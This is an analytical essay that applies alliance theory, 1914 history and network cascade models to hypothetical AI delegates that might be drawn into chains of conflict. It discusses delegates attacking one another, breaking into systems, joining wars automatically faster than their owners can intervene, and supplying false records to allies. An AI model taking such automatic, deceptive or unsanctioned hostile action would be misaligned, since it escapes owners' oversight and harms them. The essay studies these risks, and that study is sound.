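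Suppose Chloe's delegate is deciding whether to give Ben's a firm pledge. The pledge would raise the chance that Ben's drags it into a fight from 5% to 25%. Such a fight would mean a loss of 20, so the pledge adds 4 to its expected losses. If Ana's delegate attacked Chloe's, the pledge would lower the chance that Ben's deserts it from 50% to 10%. Fighting alone would mean an extra loss of 60, so the pledge also reduces its expected losses by 24 multiplied by the probability that Ana's attacks.

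The pledge is worth giving once Chloe's delegate puts the chance of an attack above one in six. A delegate should therefore keep its distance from a reckless partner if it expects peace, and stay allied with it if it expects war. But this makes pledges firmest when war already looks likely, which is when a reckless partner can do the most harm.

### How a dependable ally makes its partner bolder

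Ben's delegate can foresee that Chloe's will follow, which changes the risk of striking first. In the earlier example of preemption, where peace was worth 100 to each side, striking first was better once the chance of an imminent attack exceeded 37.5%. The table adds help from Chloe's delegate to that example.

| Help from Chloe's delegate | Ben's result if it strikes first | Ben's result if Ana's strikes first | Suspicion at which Ben's strikes |
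|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 20 | 37.5% |
| Equally useful either way | 85 | 60 | 37.5% |
| Too late if Ana's strikes first | 85 | 25 | 20% |
| Given only if Ana's strikes first | 70 | 60 | 75% |

So having an ally doesn't always make a delegate bolder. If help halves Ben's losses however the war starts, his delegate needs as much suspicion as before to strike. It becomes bolder when help is worth more to an attacker than to a victim, which is likely when attack is easy, because a victim may be defeated before help arrives. The belief that attack is easy, which ties Chloe's delegate to Ben's, therefore also makes Ben's delegate quicker to strike.

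Chloe's agent might try to prevent this by promising help only if Ana's agent strikes first, as many defensive pacts do. That would raise the threshold to 75%. But if attack is easy, Ben's agent has reason to doubt that Chloe's would stick to this condition. In the earlier table, Chloe's agent joined a war that Ben's had started, because letting Ben's fall would have been worse.

Ana's delegate can foresee this too. If it expects Chloe's delegate to join the war, it may attack Chloe's before Chloe's has done anything. A bystander can then end up in the war without deciding to join, because its attacker assumed it would.

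### July 1914

On 28 June 1914 an assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and, with Germany's backing, declared war on it a month later. Russia mobilised in support of Serbia, and within about a week Germany, France and Britain were fighting too. Roads to the Great War (2023), a history blog, notes that Germany and Russia had averted war in 1912 and 1913. The alliances already existed then, so they alone can't explain the war in 1914.

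Christensen and Snyder argue that German war planning drove everybody else's calculations. An earlier German plan called for a limited attack on Russia while defending against France. If France chose not to attack strong German defences, a war over the Balkans might stay in the east. But Alfred von Schlieffen, who later headed the German General Staff, believed that France would easily break through those defences. He planned to defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia. A war over a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Russia would therefore begin with a German invasion of France.

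The plan also left few German troops facing Russia in the first weeks, so Germany became more dependent on Austria-Hungary's army and had to run risks to keep it intact. A delegate could make itself similarly dependent by using its computing power for attack and relying on allies for defence.

In 1909 France gave Russia very little support in a dispute with Austria-Hungary over Bosnia, and in 1911 Russia did little for France in a confrontation with Germany over Morocco. French leaders came to think that war with Germany was almost inevitable, and that facing it alone was a greater danger than being dragged into a war by Russia. In November 1912, when Austria-Hungary mobilised part of its army during a Balkan war, the French leader Raymond Poincaré told the Russian ambassador that "if Russia goes to war, France will also". His defence minister scolded the Russian military attaché for Russia's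 weak response. Some French officials even thought a war over the Balkans desirable, because Russia would then be sure to take part.

The Russians were more careful. An emergency review had found their military stocks too low for a war, and they believed Germany was holding Austria-Hungary back.

Russia's change of mind is the best evidence for the theory. Around 1910 its generals expected Germany to attack Russia first, but they still resisted a tighter alliance. If Germany attacked France instead, they wanted to wait until their army was complete, about two weeks after the French began. Soon afterwards they decided that Germany would almost certainly strike France first. Although this should have made it easy to wait, they tied themselves more closely to France, because they now expected the fighting in the west to end within weeks, and a quick French defeat would leave Russia to face Germany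 alone. A French officer had predicted that the first battles would probably settle the campaign by the twentieth or thirtieth day after mobilisation.

In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its army was ready. Germany moved two army corps from the west to meet the invasion, which may have helped France slightly. It also surrounded and destroyed a Russian army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg. Historians have often explained Russia's haste by its need for French loans, but Soviet archival research suggests that fear of a French collapse mattered more.

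Britain, protected by the Channel and its fleet, was the least vulnerable power and made the smallest commitment. It sent about four divisions at first and relied largely on French and Russian soldiers until 1916, when both allies seemed close to exhaustion.

The four powers thus fit the theory, as the most exposed were the most tightly bound. But Christensen and Snyder built the theory to explain the two world wars, so fitting these cases is weaker evidence for it than a correct prediction would have been. Some of the beliefs may also have been excuses, as French estimates of German defences sometimes were in the 1930s. Generals who wanted a war of movement in 1914 had a motive to exaggerate attack's chances of success.

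Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, give another reason why the crisis spread. The powers of western Europe traded heavily with one another and had much to lose from a war, while those in the east depended less on trade. On this account, when the western powers made their promises firmer so that others would believe them, they left the decision about war to partners with less reason to avoid it.

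### Why the war began and why it widened

Tierney (2011), in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, argues that the logic of chain-ganging is flawed and that chain-ganging didn't cause the outbreak of war in 1914. He draws on research into how allies restrain one another. A state that would have to join its ally's war has a strong reason to prevent it. The state's threat to stay out may be empty, but it can also withhold money and weapons, or warn the ally that it will support a compromise. In 1912, Russia believed that Germany was restraining Austria-Hungary, which suggests that contemporaries thought such restraint could work.

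Christensen and Snyder replied in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* that Tierney had attributed to them a theory they didn't hold. They had explained why European wars spread across the continent, not why wars begin. They added that some of the factors in their original article are useful for assessing Tierney's claim that conflict and alliances depend on whether states are hawks or doves.

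Christensen and Snyder's own evidence partly supports Tierney on that last point. France was more eager than Russia for a firm stand in 1912, so it is odd to describe France as dragged along unwillingly by its ally. But they also note that even the historians who blame Germany most accept that it didn't want a world war. Germany may have favored a small war in the Balkans but entered the larger one reluctantly.

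The reply seems to me too tidy, because the causes of a war's beginning and of its spread aren't separate.

A government considering starting a war has to guess who will join the war. Expecting help may embolden it, but it may hold back if it expects its enemy to get help too.

### What the statistics on alliances show

If emboldening were the main effect, states with allies should get into more conflicts. If deterrence were, they should get into fewer.

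Leeds (2003), in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, argues that alliances affect the chance of conflict because a potential attacker can use them to judge whether others are likely to step in. In the bargaining model, suppose Ana's and Ben's delegates dispute 100 hours of computing time, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 hours by fighting. Ben's delegate has a 40% chance of winning alone and a 70% chance with help from Chloe's. If Ana's delegate doesn't know about the alliance, it expects 50 hours from a fight, while Ben's, counting on Chloe's help, expects 60, so no division of the 100 hours can satisfy both. If Ana's does know, it expects only 20, and any split that gives Ben's between 60 and 80 hours is better for both than fighting. An open alliance can therefore prevent a war, though Ben's delegate gets a better deal as a result.

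Jesse Johnson and Leeds then examined defence pacts worldwide from 1816 to 2001. According to *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011), a summary of their work, countries with these pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others. The second finding counts against the idea that pacts generally embolden their members.

Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015), in *Do Alliances Really Deter*, challenged this with a different design. They divided the record into ten-year observations, noted whether an alliance formed in the fifth year, and compared how often conflict occurred before and after. Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* (2015) summarises their evidence as showing that alliances don't prevent war, and adds that the analysis leaves out strategic benefits that many scholars value.

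Comparing dispute rates before and after a pact can mislead, because states look for allies when they expect trouble. Suppose two states normally have a 2% chance of a dispute each year, rising hostility lifts it to 10%, and one of them then signs a pact that lowers it to 7%. Disputes are more common after the pact than in normal years, although the pact prevented three in ten of those that would otherwise have happened. Adding a comparison with states that signed no pact doesn't remove the problem if hostility rose only for the states that signed.

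Leeds and Johnson (2017) replied in *Theory, data, and deterrence* that their result survives many of their critics' changes in method. One change does affect the result, but they think it suits a different question, whether alliances are among the steps by which rivals move towards war. They add that their result and this steps-to-war idea can both be true.

*When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* offers a way to reconcile the two views. It uses a formal model to work out when pacts should provoke conflict and when they should deter it, then re-analyses both sets of data. The results suggest that pacts provoke conflict only when the two sides have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter it when they do. An old enemy may learn little from a pact that it didn't already suspect, while a stranger may see the pact as the start of a hostile plan. If this carried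 over to delegates it would be bad news, since most pairs of them would be strangers.

The question remains unsettled. Williams tests the competing hypotheses in a course text and finds no significant relationship between defensive alliances and the start of conflicts, but suspects that the measures are too crude.

In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Beckley found that over several decades the United States' many alliances drew it into far fewer conflicts than many observers assume. This is weak evidence about chain-ganging, because no American ally is so strong that its defeat would leave the United States exposed. Waltz's argument therefore also predicts that the United States can stay out of its allies' wars.

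Allies don't always follow. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, estimate that states honoured about two-thirds of the alliances triggered by war over the past two centuries. The estimate covers all kinds of alliances, and attackers may pick victims whose allies look unreliable, which would make allies in general seem less reliable than they are.

Even so, a two-thirds chance of help could be enough to spread a war. In the preemption example, a delegate that expected its victim's ally to join with that probability would attack the ally too, since the threshold was only 37.5%. Strong defences raised the threshold to about 92%, so the delegate would then leave the ally alone.

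### Which delegates could drag others in

Among billions of delegates of similar strength, one delegate's first strike usually wouldn't draw in the others. If Ana's delegate takes over Ben's, it doubles in strength, but it then has billions of possible targets. Unless it has a particular reason to pick Chloe's, the chance that Chloe's comes next is about one in eight billion. If Chloe's delegate values survival at 100 units, joining the fight to remove that risk would be worth less than a millionth of a unit.

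The problem returns if the delegates on each AI model act together as a bloc. The four models hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of all power. If the 40% bloc takes over the 20% bloc, it will hold 60% and can defeat everybody else. The 30% bloc therefore has to prevent the takeover, even if the 20% bloc started the war. Germany was in a similar position with Austria-Hungary, but here each side would have billions of people behind it.

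Members of a bloc can also drag one another into war. Suppose a million delegates agree to defend any member whatever it has done, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per day of starting a reckless fight. The chance that at least one does so on a given day is about 63%. With a thousand members it would be 0.1%. A large bloc with an unconditional pledge therefore has to worry about every member, whereas the great powers of 1914 had to worry about one or two reckless partners. Gartzke and Lupu's point also applies here, because the delegates most likely to start a fight are those whose owners have little to lose, including delegates that somebody created last week and plans to delete.

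Small groups of delegates could become chained together by sharing systems. Suppose Ben's and Chloe's delegates keep copies of each other's passwords so that either can restore the other after a failure. Ana's delegate has a 50% chance of breaking into Ben's, and if it succeeds, it finds the passwords and has a 90% chance of getting into Chloe's. Chloe's delegate therefore has a 55% chance of surviving if it does nothing. If it helps defend Ben's, the chance of a break-in there falls to 10% and its own chance of surviving rises to 91%. That gain is worth 36 to Chloe's delegate, which would lose 20 by fighting, so it joins. Without the shared passwords, breaking into Ben's might give Ana's delegate only a 1% chance against Chloe's, which would then stay out. Pooled computing power or a common defence system would have a similar effect.

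But Chloe's delegate can change its passwords and abandon its partner, whereas Germany couldn't move away from Russia. If leaving takes a second and means a loss of 1, it is far better than a war that means a loss of 20. Shared systems therefore chain delegates together only where leaving is slow or means a large loss, as it might if they had bought servers jointly, or where an attack would come before they could leave.

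Delegates that run on the same AI model have a link that is harder to cut. If Ana's delegate finds an attack that works on Ben's, it also learns how to get into Chloe's, and changing passwords doesn't help if the flaw is in the model. Chloe's delegate might join the fight to stop Ana's from learning this, but it might do better to ask its developer to fix the flaw, if the developer is quick enough.

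### When allies have seconds to object

In 1914, a month passed between the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and Austria-Hungary's declaration of war on Serbia, and Germany could have used that time to hold its ally back. An AI delegate might go from suspicion to attack in seconds, leaving its allies far less time to restrain it.

Delegates could also argue faster than diplomats. If Ben's delegate needs ten seconds to prepare an attack and Chloe's can object within one second, they have time for several rounds of argument. But if Chloe herself had to decide whether to restrain Ben's delegate, she would be too late, just as she would be if she had to approve help.

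Speed also encourages allies to promise help in advance. Russia committed itself to France when it came to expect a war to be decided within weeks. If a delegate expects its partner to fall within seconds, help decided on after the attack will come too late. It has to make the help automatic, which may commit it to fights its partner starts. Chloe's delegate could try to check who struck first, but Ben's can supply false records. In the earlier dispute over probing, each side also had honest grounds to think the other was about to attack.

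Delegates might avoid this by making only defensive help automatic, such as spare capacity or repairs to security flaws, and leaving any counterattack to a slower decision that their owners can take part in. This would protect a partner under attack without committing anyone to its war. The risk is that a partner that can count on others for its defence has more of its own power left for attack.

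### A shared mistake about attack and defence

Most of the powers of 1914 overestimated how easy attack would be. Delegates could be even more likely to share such a mistake, because billions of them may run on a few models and form the same estimate from the same training. A population on one model might have hardly any delegates that doubted the common view and held back, as Britain did in 1914, while a varied population might have some.

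Overestimating defence would cause different problems from overestimating attack. If delegates believe that defence is strong, as Zuckerberg expects it to become in cybersecurity, they will tend to pass the buck. That does little harm if they are right, since each can hold out alone. If they are wrong and an attacker knows it, the attacker can take them one at a time, as Hitler did. If they believe that attack is easy when it isn't, they will rush into each other's wars expecting a quick result. Christensen and Snyder think this happened in 1914, when the belief that conquest was easy widened the war and the actual difficulty of conquest made it long.

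## How far a war spreads through a web of alliances

When an ally joins a war because it fears its partner's defeat, each of its other allies has to decide whether to follow. A fight between two delegates might stop after a handful have joined or spread to billions, depending mostly on how many others each new entrant brings in.

### When small wars become general ones

Suppose that each delegate has about 20 pacts with partners chosen at random from the population, and that when one party to a pact goes to war, the other joins 4% of the time. Each entrant then brings in 20 × 4% = 0.8 others on average, and these bring in another 0.64. The total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so the average war involves about five delegates, however large the population is. This calculation and the later ones about delegates are illustrations.

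At 6%, each entrant brings in 1.2 others, and the sum grows without limit. Some wars still die out early, because by chance the first few pacts draw nobody in. Let *s* be the share of the population that ends up fighting in a general war. A delegate stays out only if none of its pacts draws it in. If the number of pacts varies from one delegate to the next as it would by chance (a Poisson distribution), the probability of that is e^(−1.2*s*), so

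*s* = 1 − e^(−1.2*s*)

The solution is about 31%. The chance that a war becomes general satisfies the same equation, since a war stays small only if it dies out along each of the first delegate's pacts. So about 31% of wars become general, and each of those draws in about 31% of the population, or 2.5 billion of the eight billion delegates. If each delegate took a second to join, the first billion would be fighting within about two minutes.

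| Chance that a pact draws its holder in | Others each entrant brings in | Wars that become general | Average size of the other wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | None | 1.7 |
| 4% | 0.8 | None | 5 |
| 4.9% | 0.98 | None | 50 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 31% | 5.7 |
| 10% | 2 | 80% | 1.7 |

The change comes at 5%, which is one divided by the number of pacts. A delegate could easily manage 200 pacts, and the threshold would then be 0.5%. Small wars also give little warning, because those that die out at 6% are hardly bigger than those at 4%. (The figures follow only one side's recruits. The delegate under attack has pacts too, and if both sides recruit, 53% of wars at 6% become general.)

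### Clusters, hubs and delegates that wait for company

Real alliances are seldom random, since a delegate's partners often have pacts with one another. In the extreme case, delegates form closed groups of 21, where each has pacts with the other 20 and nobody else. A war can then involve at most 21 delegates, even if every delegate joins its partners' wars.

War can easily spread beyond groups like this, though. If the whole group always joins when one member fights, and each of its 21 members has one pact that draws in an outsider 6% of the time, the group brings in 21 × 6% = 1.26 other groups on average. Because that is more than one, the war can again spread without limit.

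Some delegates may also have far more pacts than others. If 99% of delegates have 10 pacts each and the other 1%, perhaps the agents of large insurers or security firms, have 1,010, the average is still 20, but about half of all pacts lead to one of these hubs. A delegate drawn in through a pact therefore has 514 other pacts on average, and the threshold falls from 5% to about 0.2%. At 4%, which was below the old threshold, each hub that joins brings in about 40 others. If the hubs stay neutral, each delegate that joins brings in only about 0.18 others on average, so 1% of the population can decide whether wars spread.

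In these examples, a single fighting ally can be enough to draw a delegate in. Delegates might instead wait until at least two of their allies are fighting, as with the pledges that bind only if enough others make them. When alliances are formed at random, this rule nearly always stops the spread of a war at once, because two allies fighting together rarely share a third ally.

Clusters undo that protection. In a long ring where each delegate is allied with the two nearest on each side, two neighbours who go to war together draw in the delegate next to them, because it is allied with both. The next delegate then has two allies at war and joins too, and the war spreads around the whole ring. So clusters limit the spread of war when one ally is enough to draw a delegate in, but help it spread when it takes two.

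Extra pacts can also make a war less likely to spread. If delegates join once a tenth of their allies are fighting, one with ten pacts will follow a single ally into war, but one with 20 will wait for a second. The rule delegates use to decide when to join may therefore matter more than the number of pacts they have.

### How enemies of enemies become two camps

Balance theory, which the psychologist Fritz Heider began in the 1940s, explains which alliances form, starting from the idea that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. It treats every relationship as friendly or hostile and looks at groups of three. A group is balanced if all three are friends, or if two friends share an enemy. It is unbalanced if one delegate is friends with two that are enemies of each other, or if all three are enemies.

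Cartwright and Harary proved in 1956 that if everyone is either a friend or an enemy of everyone else, and every triangle is balanced, then either all are friends or they form two hostile camps. This is because any two friends of a given member, such as Ana's delegate, must be friends with each other, or the triangle would have one hostile side. For the same reason, each of its friends must be an enemy of each of its enemies. Any two of its enemies must also be friends, or the triangle would have three hostile sides.

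Antal, Krapivsky and Redner's *Dynamics of Social Balance on Networks* compares two rules by which a population that starts with random friendships and enmities might reach such a state.

Their local rule repairs an unbalanced triangle by changing one relationship, regardless of the effect on other triangles. If the triangle has one hostile side, the two enemies make up with probability *p*, and one of the friendships breaks with probability 1 − *p*.

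- When *p* is above one half, everybody ends up friends, and the time this takes grows only with the logarithm of the population.
- When *p* is below one half, a finite population eventually splits into two camps. But the time grows roughly as e^(*N*²) for *N* members, so a large population would in practice never get there. At *p* = 1/3, about half of all relationships are friendly at any moment, and they keep changing.

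Under the constrained rule, nobody changes a relationship if that would increase the total number of unbalanced triangles. The population then settles quickly, again in a time that grows with the logarithm of its size. If fewer than about 40% of relationships are friendly at the start, it splits into two camps of nearly equal size. Between 40% and about 65%, one camp is larger, and above about 65% everybody ends up friends.

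The rule that takes more thought is thus the one that quickly produces two camps. Delegates could probably follow it better than people can, since they can check how changing sides would affect many third parties before they do it. In the coalition models, looking ahead protected Chloe's delegate from the other two. Here it would leave nobody between the two camps, which on Wayman's reasoning makes war more likely.

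The physicists' companion article, *Social Balance on Networks*, applies the idea to Europe before the First World War. In 1872 Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia were partners in the Three Emperors' League. Germany and Austria-Hungary allied with Italy in 1882, and an agreement between Germany and Russia lapsed in 1890. Russia and France formed an alliance between 1891 and 1894. Britain reached an understanding with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, which left two blocs of three. The article concludes that balance is a natural outcome but "not necessarily a good one". The history fits the idea, but six countries can form two blocs for many reasons, and the article doesn't test other explanations.

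The constrained rule can also get stuck. Suppose three hostile blocs have three delegates each. Two delegates from different blocs are enemies, and they form a triangle with each of the other seven delegates. Four of these triangles are balanced, because the third delegate belongs to the same bloc as one of the pair. The other three are unbalanced, because the third delegate belongs to the remaining bloc. If the pair made peace, three triangles would become balanced but four would become unbalanced, so they stay enemies. Antal and colleagues found that stuck states like this greatly outnumber the balanced ones, but that a large population starting at random almost never reaches them.

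Delegates might start in blocs, one for each AI model, rather than at random. If the four models that hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the delegates formed mutually hostile blocs, members of the two smallest would have reason to make peace, since their enmity forms 70 unbalanced triangles for every 30 balanced ones. If they did so before anyone else changed sides, the result would be three hostile blocs with 40%, 30% and 30%, which is a stuck arrangement.

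The weakest part of the theory is its assumption that everybody has a relationship with everybody else. *Balance correlations, agentic zeros, and networks* finds that between 75% and 99% of pairs of countries were neither allied nor openly hostile from 1816 to 2007. Among billions of delegates, nearly all pairs would be strangers. Most triangles would then be incomplete, and neighbourhoods could divide in different ways without forming two worldwide camps. Hostility could still become widespread if delegates began to take sides in quarrels between strangers. *Heider Balance* describes a model in which peace changes abruptly to war as third parties gain influence over each relationship. Returning that influence to its earlier level doesn't restore peace, because the change back happens at a lower level.

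### Predicting who sides with whom

Balance theory treats every relationship as equally strong and every country as equally important. *A Landscape Theory of Aggregation* (1993), by the political scientists Robert Axelrod and D. Scott Bennett, drops both assumptions. In their theory, each pair of countries has a propensity, positive or negative, to work together. A country's frustration is high when it is in the same camp as countries it tends to oppose, or in a different camp from those it tends to work with, and larger countries count for more. Countries change sides one at a time, whenever that lowers their frustration, until no country can lower its frustration by switching alone.

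That end point isn't always the one with the least frustration. Suppose Ana's and Ben's delegates are close partners, as are Chloe's and Dan's, and each delegate is a mild rival of both delegates in the other pair. A frustration score could add 3 points for each pair of partners in different camps and subtract 1 point for each pair of rivals in different camps, so a lower score is better. If all four delegates are in one camp, the score is 0. If one leaves alone, the score rises to 3 − 2 = 1, so nobody leaves. But if Ana's and Ben's leave together, it falls to −4. Axelrod and Bennett assumed shortsighted leaders who take small steps, and they would stay in the single camp. Delegates that negotiate in groups could find the better move and split into two camps.

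Axelrod and Bennett tested the theory on how seventeen European nations lined up in the Second World War. There are 65,536 ways to divide seventeen nations into two camps, so a close match by luck would be very unlikely. In their 1998 *Response to Galam's Comment*, they wrote that for several sets of inputs, the predictions compared favourably with what happened. However, the theory was published half a century after the war, and they could choose which kinds of friendship and rivalry to count.

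The theory also put Portugal, which was neutral, in the Axis camp. Hatamian found in *On Alliance Prediction by Energy Minimization, Neutrality and Separation of Players* that Portugal leaves that camp if the model either lets nations be neutral or accounts for the distance between them. A method that has to put every nation in a camp predicts a general war every time.

### Why alliances alone don't settle

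Jackson and Nei (2014), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, asked whether any web of alliances could last if countries kept only the pacts they needed. In their model, a country can attack together with any of its allies, and the victim's other allies defend it. The attackers win if their combined strength is more than *γ* times the defenders', where *γ* measures the advantage of defence. A web is stable if three conditions hold:

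1. Nobody is open to a successful attack.
2. No two countries could form a new alliance that would let them conquer somebody.
3. Every alliance is needed, so that a country dropping one would become open to attack.

With three or more countries, no web with any alliances meets all three conditions, however strong or weak the countries are and whatever the advantage of defence. In a ring of five equal countries, for example, each is allied with its two neighbours. If two countries that aren't neighbours form a new pact, one of them can lead three others, including both of the victim's allies, against the fifth. The victim is safe only if it can hold out alone against all four, but then it doesn't need its allies and would drop them.

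The only stable arrangement is to have no alliances, which requires that the weakest country can withstand any two others together. Three equal delegates would need a *γ* of at least 2. If software becomes secure enough for that, delegates might need no military pacts, and a war would then have no alliances to spread through.

Jackson and Nei found that trade can make alliances stable, partly because countries keep trading partners as allies even when they don't need them for defence, and the extra allies deter attack. Suppose the best number of trading partners is 20 and no two countries share more than *k* allies. The web is then stable if *γ* is at least (20 + 1)/(20 − *k* − 1). This threshold is 21/17, or about 1.24, if two countries never share more than two allies. It rises to 21/9, or about 2.33, if they can share ten, because shared allies can join an attack instead of helping the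 victim.

The other reason is that conquering a partner ends the trade with it. If that loss is large enough compared with the spoils, nobody attacks a partner, and the web is stable with any pattern of shared allies once *γ* is at least 21/19, or about 1.11. The threat of losing trade is less likely to protect delegates, since they can easily replace trading partners.

Having few allies in common protects each delegate from attack by its own partners, but it also makes the web resemble the scattered one in which a 6% chance per pact led to general war. Jackson and Nei's model doesn't capture this tradeoff because in it only the direct allies of the attacker and the victim fight, so a war can't spread to allies of allies.

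Their historical data show a sharp change around 1950.

| | Before 1950 | After 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances per country | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Chance that an alliance still exists five years later | 69.5% | 94.9% |

Wars also became rarer, falling from 0.00056 a year per pair of countries between 1820 and 1959 to 0.00005 between 1960 and 2000. Meanwhile, exports rose from 7% of world output in 1950 to 25% in 2012.

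This is roughly what the model predicts if trade made alliances worth keeping. But Jackson and Nei say the figures don't prove causation, since incomes and the number of democracies also rose. Nuclear weapons also spread, though they argue these can't explain the change alone, because most countries don't have them and the model allows defenders to have any degree of advantage. Their argument depends on countries dropping every alliance they don't need, which real governments may not do.

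They also found that the more two countries traded, the less likely they were to be at war with each other. For newly started wars, however, the relationship isn't statistically significant once they account for correlation between observations of the same pair in different years. In *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?*, Choi (2024) re-examined a finding that countries start fewer armed disputes with states whose allies they trade with. He reproduced it for disputes but found no significant effect on war. Wars are rare, so his estimate for war is imprecise and doesn't rule out a useful effect.

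States had more allies after 1950, which would have made wars spread more easily if alliances had been scattered at random. With 2.5 allies per state, a war can spread widely only if each pact has more than about a 40% chance of drawing in an ally. With 10.5, the chance needed is under 10%. But the newer alliances formed large clusters by region and ideology, linked by a few larger states. How far a war spread would have depended heavily on whether those states joined, much as the spread of a conflict among delegates would depend on the hubs.

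Countries on the same side of a war often weren't allied with each other. Jackson and Nei looked at 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 in which at least one side had three or more countries. Only 61% of the possible alliances within attacking coalitions existed, and 33% within defending ones. None of the wars had a fully allied coalition on both sides. A theory that sorts all countries into blocs therefore misses much of how countries came to join these wars.

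### Fixed or shifting coalitions

Wars were less common in the period when alliances lasted longer. About 31% of alliances disappeared within five years before 1950, compared with 5% afterwards. Lasting alliances may make war less likely, but wars break alliances, so some of the earlier turnover may be a result of war. The comparison also covers how often wars started, not how far they spread. The war of 1914 spread through alliances that had mostly been in place for seven to 32 years.

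Shifting coalitions can limit the spread of a war if delegates can leave their pacts before being drawn in. Suppose each delegate that enters the war has a 6% chance of drawing in any other given delegate through a pact, and so brings in 1.2 others on average. If half of the delegates that would have been drawn in cancel their pacts first, the chance falls to 3% and the average to 0.6. The great powers of 1914 couldn't safely leave their alliances, but a delegate with many other possible partners might be able to.

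Partners that leave so easily may also deter fewer attacks. Suppose that there are eight new fights a day when pacts are loose, and each entrant brings in 0.8 others on average. Those fights involve about 40 delegates altogether. If firmer pacts halve the number of fights but raise the average to 1.2, there is a 78% chance each day that at least one of the four fights becomes a general war. Deterrence would have to prevent almost every fight to make up for each entrant bringing in more than one other.

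Fixed coalitions contain a war better when they are closed groups with few outside pacts, because the war then has few ways to spread to other groups. They can lose this advantage if members swap partners with other groups during the war, since each swap creates a new pact through which it can spread.

So shifting coalitions seem to protect better against general war if delegates can leave before a partner's fight reaches them. If they can't, small closed groups seem safer. Two large fixed camps would be the worst arrangement for containing a war, because a quarrel between any two members on opposite sides could draw in everyone. They might still have fewer quarrels, as many people think happened during the Cold War.

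### When delegates on the same model decide alike

All these calculations assume that delegates decide independently, but delegates running on the same AI model may not. In every row of the table, a pact draws its holder into a war 4% of the time on average, and each delegate has 20 randomly assigned pacts.

| How delegates decide | Wars that become general | Share of population in a general war |
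|---|---|---|
| Independently | None | – |
| All alike, joining in 4% of quarrels | 4% | Nearly everyone |
| Alike within each of four models, each joining in 4% of quarrels | 14% | 8% or more |
| Independently, but with a 20% chance of joining in one quarrel out of 20 and about 3.2% in the rest | 4.9% | 98% |

With one model, 96% of quarrels bring in nobody and the rest bring in nearly everybody. With the four models described earlier, at least one model joins in about 15% of quarrels. Even if only the smallest model joins, the war spreads through most of its delegates, because each has about two pacts with others on the same model. Dividing delegates among four models therefore makes general wars smaller but more frequent. It would take thousands of models that decide independently to come close to the top row.

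The last row is more worrying, because delegates there decide separately and only share a trigger, such as a false report that makes every quarrel look like an attack on all of them. Someone who measured only how often delegates join on average, over many quarrels, would get 4% and conclude that wars stay small. The test would have to measure how often delegates join the same quarrel.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a related pattern in electricity markets, where trading agents herd and make the market volatile. The paper uses scenarios rather than experiments, so it shows how such behaviour could arise but not how common it would be.

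Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, expect population-wide failures when agents operate on public infrastructure with no central authority. They argue that the means of control then shift beyond the deploying organisation, towards shared rules and collective action.

The developer of a widely used model might have more reach than that. If each pact has a 6% chance of drawing in an ally, a war stops spreading when about a sixth of the population never joins an ally's war, because each entrant then brings in fewer than one other on average. A developer with 20% of all delegates could achieve this with one update if its users accepted it, much as vaccinating part of a population can stop an epidemic. But an aggressor would also learn from the update that a fifth of all delegates won't help its victims, unless the update still let them help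 in defence.

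## Commitments that bind AI agents and what they do to alliances

A developer that programs its delegates never to join an ally's war has made a commitment that allies can't talk the delegates out of. States find such commitments hard to make because a government can break a treaty, and allies have often stayed out of wars they had promised to join. The coalition models described earlier assume that no promise is binding. AI agents might be able to bind themselves, which would change how alliances form and fail.

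*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) classifies commitments by whether an agent can make them alone or needs others to consent, and by whether they are unconditional or depend on what others do. The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is conditional, since each American state that signs it promises its electoral votes to the winner of the national vote only if enough other states do the same.

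### Stakes and locked hardware

A delegate could deposit something valuable with a neutral party and agree to lose it if it breaks its word. In the earlier example where defence is easy, Chloe's delegate gets 95 by staying out of Ben's war and 78 by joining, so a deposit of more than 17 would make joining the better choice. But separate deposits for 200 pacts would tie up about 3,400 units, 34 times the value the delegate puts on survival. A single deposit covering all the pacts would tie up less, but a delegate that lost it by deserting one partner could then desert the rest without losing anything more.

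Hardware could also enforce commitments. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that let the users of AI chips adopt a set of rules for a fixed time. The user couldn't revoke the rules during that time, and the device could prove to others that they were in force. Parties could promise to renew early, so that a missed renewal would warn their allies. If year-long pledges were due for renewal a month before they expired, allies would have a month to prepare for a desertion.

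### Programs that read one another

A third method is to let others read a delegate's decision procedure. Suppose Ana's and Ben's delegates each choose once between attacking the other and holding back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both attack, each gets 1. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, let the players submit programs that can read each other before acting. Ana's delegate could submit this one:

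*If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, attack.*

If Ben's delegate submits the same text, both programs hold back and each delegate gets 3. If it submits anything else, the comparison fails, Ana's program attacks, and Ben's delegate gets at most 1. Neither delegate can gain by changing its program, so they keep the peace even though they play only once and have no court to enforce a deal or reputation to protect.

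Tennenholtz proved more generally that, with any number of players, programs like this can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if all the others worked against it. Some of these outcomes are very unequal. If Ana's delegate always holds back and Ben's attacks half the time, Ana's averages 1.5 and Ben's averages 4. Both do better than under mutual attack, so a pair of programs could sustain this outcome. The proof considers only one player changing its program at a time, so it doesn't rule out Ana's and Ben's delegates switching together to overrun Chloe's.

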